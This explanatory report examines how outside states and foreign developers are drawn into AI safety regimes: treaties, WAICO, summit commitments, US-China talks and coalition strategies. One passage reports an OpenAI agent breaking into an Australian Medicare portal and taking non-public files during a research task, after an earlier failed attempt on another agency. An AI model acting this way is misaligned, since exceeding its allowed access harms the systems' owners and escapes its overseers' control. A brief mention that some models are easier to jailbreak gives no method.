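# How non-member states and foreign AI developers are brought into international AI safety regimes

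## Why do states and developers outside an AI safety regime matter?

An AI safety regime is a set of rules, commitments or institutions through which several states or companies try to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its members are the states and companies that have accepted its terms. A non-member state is one that the members refused or never invited, or that chose to stay out. A foreign developer is a company or laboratory that builds AI models and is based outside the jurisdiction whose rules are in question. Its home state may or may not be a member. OpenAI, an American company, is a foreign developer in Australia whatever agreements the United States has signed.

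As of December 2026, no binding global treaty covers the safety of the most advanced AI. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists what governments have built instead: principles from the OECD and UNESCO, voluntary codes from the G7, legislation in the European Union, a network of government safety institutes, and a framework convention that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024. The convention binds the states that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not set up a testing regime for the most capable models.

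On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada and Australia, called for mandatory testing before release and for a possible new institution under the United Nations, as the Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. Days later, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). By late October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the September call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Neither initiative is binding yet, so efforts to include outside states and developers still consist mostly of partial arrangements, national laws with effects abroad, and proposals.

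Scholars disagree about whether this patchwork is a fault. Kerry and colleagues think it is too early to consolidate, since overlapping bodies can adapt quickly and cover for one another when one fails. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, expect country-by-country regulation to leave some places with inadequate rules and others with incompatible ones. The case for overlap is reasonable for members, but overlap offers little help with a state or company that belongs to none of the bodies.

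### Who builds frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Trager and colleagues add the condition that the model must be capable enough to put public safety at risk. This matters because a model is no longer at the frontier once better ones overtake it, but any danger it posed stays the same. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that are set by training and determine what the model does. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model without the developer.

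Companies in two countries build most of these systems. American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, up from 15 in 2024, according to The Next Web (2026). Trager and colleagues reproduce a count for 2022 that lists 16 significant systems from the United States, eight from Britain and three from China. The two counts may use different criteria, but a membership list that fitted the industry in 2022 would not fit it now.

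Anthropic, an American company, has the strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, places OpenAI, Google and Meta between Anthropic and the best Chinese developer, Moonshot AI of Beijing. Estimates of how far Chinese companies lag depend on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap on cybersecurity skills alone. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. These figures all compare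 public models, and laboratories may hold stronger ones in private.

A regime that signed up every American developer but no Chinese ones would cover the leaders and miss competitors about three months to a year behind them.

### Four ways outsiders can defeat a regime

States and developers outside a regime can undermine it in four ways. Their systems can cause harm across borders; development can move to places with lax rules; competition can push members to relax their own rules; and copies of a model can spread until no one can recall them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

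AI has already caused harm across borders, on a small scale. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get at another health agency's data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told the Australians on 10 September by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff found the email a day and a half later, and the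 prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and the portal held only aggregate data, as Jose and Thomas reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026). The damage was slight, but Australia had very little control over the incident. Its own systems missed the intrusion, and it depended on a foreign company, which told it almost three months late. The agent was not on sale in Australia, so a safety rule that covered only products on the Australian market might not have applied to it. Trager and colleagues describe more serious versions of the same problem, such as a biological or chemical agent designed with AI in one country and released in another.

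A developer could move abroad to escape a safety law, though a clear case of a frontier developer doing so is hard to find. A model is a file, its builders can travel, and a government that wants an AI industry may offer light regulation to attract one. Hardware makes moving harder, because training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one, and a developer that wants to escape a rule on training must find a great many specialised chips elsewhere.

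The closest example involves export controls, which are laws that forbid the transfer of goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese laboratories responded by renting the chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, a practice that Tom's Hardware calls an open secret. No safety standard was at stake, but the work still moved to places the rule did not cover. This became harder after the US Commerce Department tightened its terms for renting out computing capacity. Data centres in the region reportedly had chips standing idle, and the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases. A place with no AI laboratory of its own can therefore matter a good deal to a regime if it has data centres.

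Competitive pressure also affects the members themselves. According to Trager and colleagues, companies in a race spend less on safety, and states hoping to give their companies an edge weaken regulation, which encourages other states to do the same. The European Union is a mixed example. In May 2026 its legislators agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses in the AI Act, the Union's main AI law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, announced its final approval on 29 June, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The postponed rules now apply from December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

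The European Commission, in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), presented the change as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, attributes the package in *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) to late technical standards, unclear governance and higher-than-expected compliance costs. The package also banned apps that produce fake nude images of real people. Competition was one cause among several, and the delayed rules concern uses of AI such as hiring, so the case is weak evidence about frontier safety in particular.

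Competition with China has worked against new AI rules in the United States. In September 2026, President Trump played down the need for checks on AI and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). His adviser David Sacks had drawn a similar lesson from the success of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3 (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*).

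Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, accepts part of this argument even though he wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. That allows a slowdown of about three months on Raschka's figures, or six or seven on Barry's. The last step of Amodei's plan is therefore to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

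The calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that the followers would keep up their pace whatever the leaders did. Many observers believe that Chinese laboratories have advanced partly by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), though several of the laboratories deny it. If the observers are right, a slowdown by the leaders would also slow the followers.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* offers another criticism of the argument. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. In Qian's view, much of the fear of China comes from mistaking its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities, and as long as nobody specifies a sufficient lead, "get ahead first" can postpone regulation indefinitely. That seems right as a criticism of how people use the argument, but it does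 not show that the pressure is imaginary, since a government that believes it is about to lose a race will behave much like one that is.

Trager and colleagues point out that companies under strict rules also have a reason to lobby for the same rules abroad, so that their rivals bear the same costs.

The most straightforward of the four reasons is that a developer cannot recall copies of a model once others have them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when the model was 64 days behind the proprietary frontier by Raschka's measure. If a tester finds a dangerous capability next year, or China joins a regime that forbids such releases, Moonshot can stop offering the file and publish a safer version, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. Closed models carry a smaller version of the same risk, because a thief can copy the file exactly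 onto an ordinary storage device.

Most people who have a copy of an open-weight model as large as Kimi K3 cannot run it, according to the software group Mozilla, whose research Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The same article puts the model's weights at about 1.56 terabytes and reports that one recommended set-up needs 64 or more AI chips. Companies, governments and well-funded criminals can still run such a model, and smaller open-weight models already fit on a single chip. Hardware requirements therefore limit who can misuse a released model, but they do not make it possible to recall it.

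### Binding a state and binding a company

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. At talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 of the 128 states in a UN weapons convention wanted a legally binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. The meeting therefore ended with a plan to work towards an accord by 2028 and no decision on whether it would have legal force, as The News International reported in *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The willing states could have written their own treaty, but it would not have bound the three that objected.

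A company is in a weaker position than a state, because a government can apply its law to a foreign company that sells to its residents, keeps staff or property on its territory or does damage there, without permission from the company's home state. Australian law already forbids computer intrusions, and a government task force is examining whether the Medicare breach broke the law and whether that law suits AI agents, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted by Jose and Thomas, thinks governments should try enforcing laws of this kind before they write new ones. The Australian government also plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027.

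Most frontier developers are private companies, so this power can reach much of frontier AI development. It has two limits. A court order has little effect on a developer with no customers, staff or assets within the court's reach. Laws on companies also do not cover what a foreign state builds for its own army or intelligence services, which is partly why Trager and colleagues leave such work out of their proposal. Regulating that work requires the state's consent.

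### The routes to outsiders

Two routes require the outsider's consent. In accession, a state formally joins an existing agreement and takes on its duties. A developer can also commit itself directly by signing, whatever its government does, as when Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.

Members can start three other routes by changing their own laws. They can make market access, meaning permission to sell to their customers, depend on safety terms. In the commentary that PYMNTS summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr urge India, Japan, Brazil and other middle powers to do this. Members can also supply inputs, above all advanced chips, only to places or companies that meet agreed conditions. Or they can recognise foreign assessments, so that a developer whose model has passed adequate tests at home need not repeat them in every country where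 it wants to sell.

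## Which states and companies can join today's arrangements?

Accession and direct signature need the consent of both the outsider and the existing members, who differ a great deal in whom they will accept. Groups use five entry tests. A group may admit only states that share certain values, usually human rights and democracy. It may look for technical capability, take members from one region, or let a host government decide whom to invite. The loosest test is sovereignty alone, which allows any state to join regardless of its form of government.

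A state that passes a test gains the right to take part, but many states lack the staff or expertise to use that right. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant international work on AI, even though hundreds of guides and frameworks exist.

### Fifteen instruments compared

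*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the entry rules of fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group finished its draft in June 2026, a month before China and 28 other states signed WAICO's founding agreement.

They recorded how each instrument admits members and how broad its membership is, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a universal body. They scored formal machinery from 0 to 5, giving a point for each of five features: a published charter, a permanent secretariat, a budget, rules for taking decisions, and a clear definition of who belongs. They also rated how strongly each founding text stresses a set of principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the ratings into an index:

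orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means that a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means that it leans towards sovereignty and development. The scale runs from −2 to +3 because two principles lower the score and three raise it, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 rather than 0.

| Instrument or institution | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Machinery |
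|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Open to all states | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Open to all states | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Open to all states | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all states | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| BRICS statement | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Seoul summit declaration | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
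| Bletchley summit declaration | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| African Union strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| ASEAN guide | Regional | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |
| OECD principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
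| Council of Europe convention | Shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |

All four instruments with a values test lean towards rights and safety, and none of the four open to every state does. The link between entry rules and orientation is weaker for the rest. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, restricts its membership but has the same orientation score as WAICO, so restricted membership does not by itself indicate a concern for safety.

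Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO fills a gap because no established body combines open membership, the absence of a values test and an agenda centred on development. However, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics comes close. It is also open to all, and its score of +1.0 is only half a point below that of China's 2023 initiative, which they place in the same part of their map as WAICO. Changing one rating on one principle would remove that difference.

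The authors accept that the coding involves judgement and that other readers might score the cases differently, and they have not yet tested whether independent coders would agree. They also scored WAICO from a statement of intentions but several of the others from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. Individual codings can be debatable. For example, the table lists the OECD's principles under capability, while the paper's text groups them with instruments tied to human rights and democracy.

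### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that "share the same values" (Council of Europe, 2024).

The Council of Europe's AI convention is open for signature by the Council's members, the European Union and the eleven non-member states that helped draft it, including the United States, Japan and Mexico (Article 30). Under Article 31, any other state can join only after the convention is in force and only if the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, invites it. Every existing party must agree to the invitation, so a single party can block an applicant.

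The convention is not in force yet. Five signatories must first ratify it, which means giving the formal consent that turns a signature into a legal commitment, and at least three of them must be members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, although Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, wrote in August that nobody had ratified. In late October the Union was still the only one of the 21 signatories listed as having ratified. It is not a member of the Council, so all three ratifications by members are still needed. Until the convention is in force, countries that did not help to draft it, such as India and Kenya, cannot join even if every signatory wants them to.

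Magliveras adds that fewer than half of the eligible states have signed. This is true of the states listed by name, but it understates European support because the European Union acts for its 27 member states, which are not listed separately. Those 27 and the 15 other Council of Europe members that have signed make up 42 of the Council's 46 members, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey. The five signatory states from outside the Council are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

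A party to the convention must ensure that its public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also have procedures for managing risks, offer remedies to people whose rights are violated, and report to a conference of the parties. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party may exempt work that protects its national security.

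Parties have more discretion over private companies. Each party must address the risks these companies create, but it may either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces three declarations on this choice. Norway will apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union will apply the principles through its AI Act to companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available there or use them there. An American developer that sells in the EU will therefore be subject to these duties under EU law, whether or not the United States ratifies the convention.

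### The OECD, the G7 and the safety institutes

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They are a recommendation, which carries political weight but no legal force. Governments outside the OECD may adhere to them, as Brazil and Egypt have done. By May 2024 the principles had 47 adherents, including the European Union. Adherents commit to promoting and carrying out the principles but face no penalty for failing to do so.

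The Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the European Union founded in 2020, was more openly meant for like-minded states. Guey and colleagues point out that its founders defined it by human rights and shared democratic values. Its members include Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, so the values test has not limited it to rich Western countries. It merged its work with the OECD's in 2024.

The G7's Hiroshima Process separates the states that write the rules from those that support them. The seven governments and the European Union agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. In May 2024 Japan launched a Friends Group, with 49 countries and regions, for governments that endorse the aims of the process. Membership carries no legal duty and no vote over the code. Companies can take part by publishing their answers to an OECD questionnaire on how they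 follow the code, though nobody certifies the answers.

The network of government AI safety institutes has the smallest membership of any body in the table. The United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is based on agreement among the participating governments rather than a treaty. Its members compare methods and test models jointly, so technical skill matters more here than in most of the other bodies.

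China was not among the ten. In early 2025 Chinese institutions formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The government bodies that specialise in testing frontier models therefore work together without China, which is home to most of the frontier developers outside the United States. Shared values may make it easier to exchange sensitive findings, but they are a poor predictor of where dangerous models will be developed.

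### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, with different terms for joining each. One of them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting open to every UN member state and to companies, researchers and civil society groups. It held its first session in July 2026. Participants can speak without accepting any rules.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and not as delegates of their governments, so Chinese and American scientists can sit on it whatever their governments think of it. The secretary-general nominates the members and the General Assembly appoints them. In February 2026, 117 states voted for the first panel, and the United States and Paraguay voted against it. The panel summarises evidence, and its mandate does not allow it to tell governments which policies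 to adopt.

Magliveras argues that these initiatives cannot produce binding law, and this is still true of the panel and the dialogue as the Assembly designed them. Magliveras also wrote in August 2026 that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI, but that is out of date because Singapore proposed a framework convention the following month. Companies that take part are unlikely to have much influence. Natorski found that governments keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating texts and carrying them out, even in forums that describe themselves as open to all stakeholders.

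### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

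Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, as saying at the launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The membership clause comes close to that. Magliveras, who reviewed the agreement article by article, found that Article 10 opens membership to any sovereign state and lists no other criteria. Applications need the approval of the Council, in which every member sits, and the Council would not have to give a reason for turning a state away. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that the Council may also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

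The Council needs two thirds of its members present to make a decision. It aims for consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. Each member, including China, has one vote, and China cannot block a decision alone once consensus has failed.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that a three-member WAICO could act on the vote of a single state. That could happen only if two members were present and one abstained, since a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. The wider worry about a very small organisation is still fair. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian government accepted it later that month and instructed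 its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Once Russia has given notice, the agreement will need only one more state to take effect.

Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the Council may adjust them for a country's level of development. WAICO may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. A foreign developer could therefore help fund WAICO but not join it. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and settle what it owes.

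Apart from these payments, members take on few obligations under the clauses that Magliveras describes. WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions include training, matching suppliers with buyers, supporting open-source development and aligning national rules and technical standards. The Council might later adopt binding safety standards as part of this alignment work, but states do not accept any by joining.

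In June, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would draw mainly developing countries, set no political condition for entry, and overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI. The first two predictions were right. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the first 37 signatories: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union. The overlap with the Global Partnership is small, consisting of Brazil, Senegal and Serbia. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention, so joining one does not rule out joining the other. The study also gave WAICO's institutional machinery a low score, which is now out of date because the agreement provides, at least on paper, for all five features that earn a point.

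A Chinese research centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 states have nearly half of the world's population, but the share is closer to 40 per cent based on current population figures. Most of these states have little AI capability of their own, and only China has developers near the frontier.

Analysts disagree about what China will gain from this. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects WAICO to normalise state control of information, which its members would then promote in more influential forums. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, sees WAICO as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks states join to get access to AI, and that Chinese norms may spread more through the models and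 data centres than through documents.

Blablová's account fits the agreement better because so few of its clauses concern rules. She also points to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (talk out of their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. She suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing. Its members would have a direct interest in this because they are likely to use those models.

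### Companies that sign for themselves

The main example of developers committing themselves directly is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced with 16 companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Most of the leading American developers signed, as did Zhipu AI of China and, from the United Arab Emirates, the company G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies joined later, including the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. The Chinese government did not sign the statement that ministers issued at the same summit.

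The commitments were more specific than anything the governments signed there. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not stay below them was not to develop or deploy the model. The companies set their own thresholds, and nobody had the power to punish a signatory that missed the deadline.

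By March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, all of them among the 20 signatories. The 12 included G42 but not Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute. Zhipu's signature showed that a Chinese company can commit directly despite political divisions, but Zhipu did not publish the promised policy on time. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, three of China's most important developers, never signed.

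### Wider membership and thinner promises

Guey and colleagues describe a trade-off in which clubs stay small to remain cohesive, while open bodies accept weak common norms in order to include more members. Their scores support this only weakly. Across the fifteen cases, the correlation between breadth of membership and formal machinery is about −0.35, which could easily be chance with so few cases. Formal machinery is also an imperfect measure of obligation, since a body can have a budget and a secretariat without requiring anything of its members.

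At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, warned that advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to cooperate but took on no specific duties. At the next summit, in Seoul six months later, ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration. Twenty-seven countries and the Union, but not China, also issued a ministerial statement that went further than the Bletchley declaration by setting out a plan to work on shared thresholds for severe risks.

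At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including China and India, endorsed a statement that dealt mostly with inclusion, sustainability and access, and much less with catastrophic risk. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, backed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which consisted of voluntary aims.

Lists of signatories grew as the safety content shrank, as the claim predicts. But the host governments had also changed the subject. France and India wanted meetings about investment and development, so their summits would probably have covered catastrophic risk less, whoever attended. Undemanding terms also do not guarantee wide support. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, and the British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal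 adequately with national security.

Small groups have not reliably produced strong obligations either. The G7 code is voluntary, the leaders' declaration in Seoul was not binding, and the Council of Europe convention, the only treaty among them, lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. The most demanding commitment of the summit series came from a group of companies in Seoul that included Chinese, Emirati and American developers.

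## Which states should come first, and what should the others be offered?

No existing arrangement includes every state it would need, so anyone designing a stronger one has to choose whose agreement to seek first. Governments, companies and researchers favour four different orders.

| Order | Founders | Outside at the start | Why outsiders might join later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China first | The two states with most of the frontier developers | Everyone else | Pressure from both powers, and a share of the benefits |
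| Democracies first | The United States and its allies | China, Russia and most developing countries | Access to advanced models and chips |
| Middle powers first | States with sizeable markets but no leading developer | The United States, China and any other state that declines | Access to the members' markets, and a say in rules their companies will face anyway |
| Every state from the start | All willing UN members | Only states that refuse | A vote on rules that others would otherwise write |

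### The United States and China first

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so an agreement between the two countries could cover most of the danger. President Xi Jinping told President Trump in September 2026 that their countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate on it, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) starts with a somewhat larger group, China and the members of NATO. Finke assumes that a few states with some ability to build frontier models will stay out at first, and expects the signatories to press them to join because the dangers would reach everyone.

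The main difficulty is that the leading state may see nothing to gain by bargaining. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", that it was ahead of China by a year or more, and that he did not want to open American work to the Chinese, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Published estimates put China about three to nine months behind, and a president who believes the lead is longer has less reason to bargain.

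Supporters of this order can answer that neither country has to give up its position to take the first steps. A government that warns its rival about a runaway AI agent gives away very little, and the warning makes the rival less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. The two governments spent much of 2026 working on modest steps like these.

In May, after Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date. The American government had announced nothing similar when the Washington think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September both governments committed in writing to a dialogue, with a session in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which nearly match,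 except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence".

On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA (2026) reported that the incident channel was not yet working a few days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and that senior officials were contacting each other directly instead. Officials were due to settle the details at the summit, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

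The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced few public results. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It quotes Xi's call for more coordination on AI risks but does not mention the incident channel or testing. The White House had not released its own account when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

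Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement also concerns decisions in war, not accidents or the testing of new models. By early December neither government had announced a working channel or an exchange of testing methods.

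A channel between governments would also depend on companies reporting their own failures promptly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese laboratories are scared of revealing anything that might hurt their reputation. American companies can be slow too. OpenAI waited about a month after documenting the Medicare breach before it told the Australians.

Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research quoted by CNA, thinks safety talks have become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Chinese officials no longer know whom to deal with in Washington. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. So far the talks are weak evidence for this order. The two governments quickly agreed on the idea of a warning channel, which is about the least demanding form of cooperation, but apparently failed to finish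 it in two months.

### Democracies first

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition on AI rules at the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that members cooperate on access to frontier models and chip trade, and wanted to exclude China, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an international forum to set global standards, possibly led by the US, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The forum would also analyse models' capabilities and risks, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. Altman's forum could in principle include China.

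The argument for starting with allies is that they can agree faster and already share secrets. They also control the best models and most of the supply chain for advanced chips, both of which outsiders want. Amodei's plan for pacing frontier AI development leaves coordination with authoritarian governments until last, when the democracies would presumably bargain from a stronger position.

China may respond to exclusion by building its own group. VOA's report on a US-led declaration in November quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, as opposing closed and exclusive groupings in AI. Defenders of the coalition can reply that it could admit more members later, and that its lead in chips and models gives China a reason to reach an agreement. But this argument holds only if the United States wants common rules. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposes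 "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both favour moderate safety rules, according to CNA. A US-led coalition is unlikely to adopt strict rules while the United States opposes international regulation.

The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at Évian that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The Brookings Institution, in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), urged the leaders to accept the companies' proposal but to give governments and civil society a place in writing the standards. That condition matters because the companies would otherwise help write the tests they must pass.

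Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect the supply chains behind AI, is the nearest thing to a working coalition. In November 2026 ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration covers the security of technology but sets no tests for dangerous models, and because two of the signatories are Gulf monarchies, the group is not strictly a coalition of democracies.

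It is not a closed bloc either. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* counts 26 signatories to Pax Silica as a whole, describes it as non-binding, and notes that Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the China-led WAICO. Within days of signing the new declaration, Australia agreed to talks with China on AI safety and governance. Members like these would probably resist any rule that forced them to choose a side.

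### Middle powers first

The statement of September 2026 is the main attempt to start without either of the leading powers. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it on the eve of the UN's annual gathering, and Stubb's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in its Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed, as did European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The list in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* extends beyond Western countries to include Kenya, South Africa, Turkey, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

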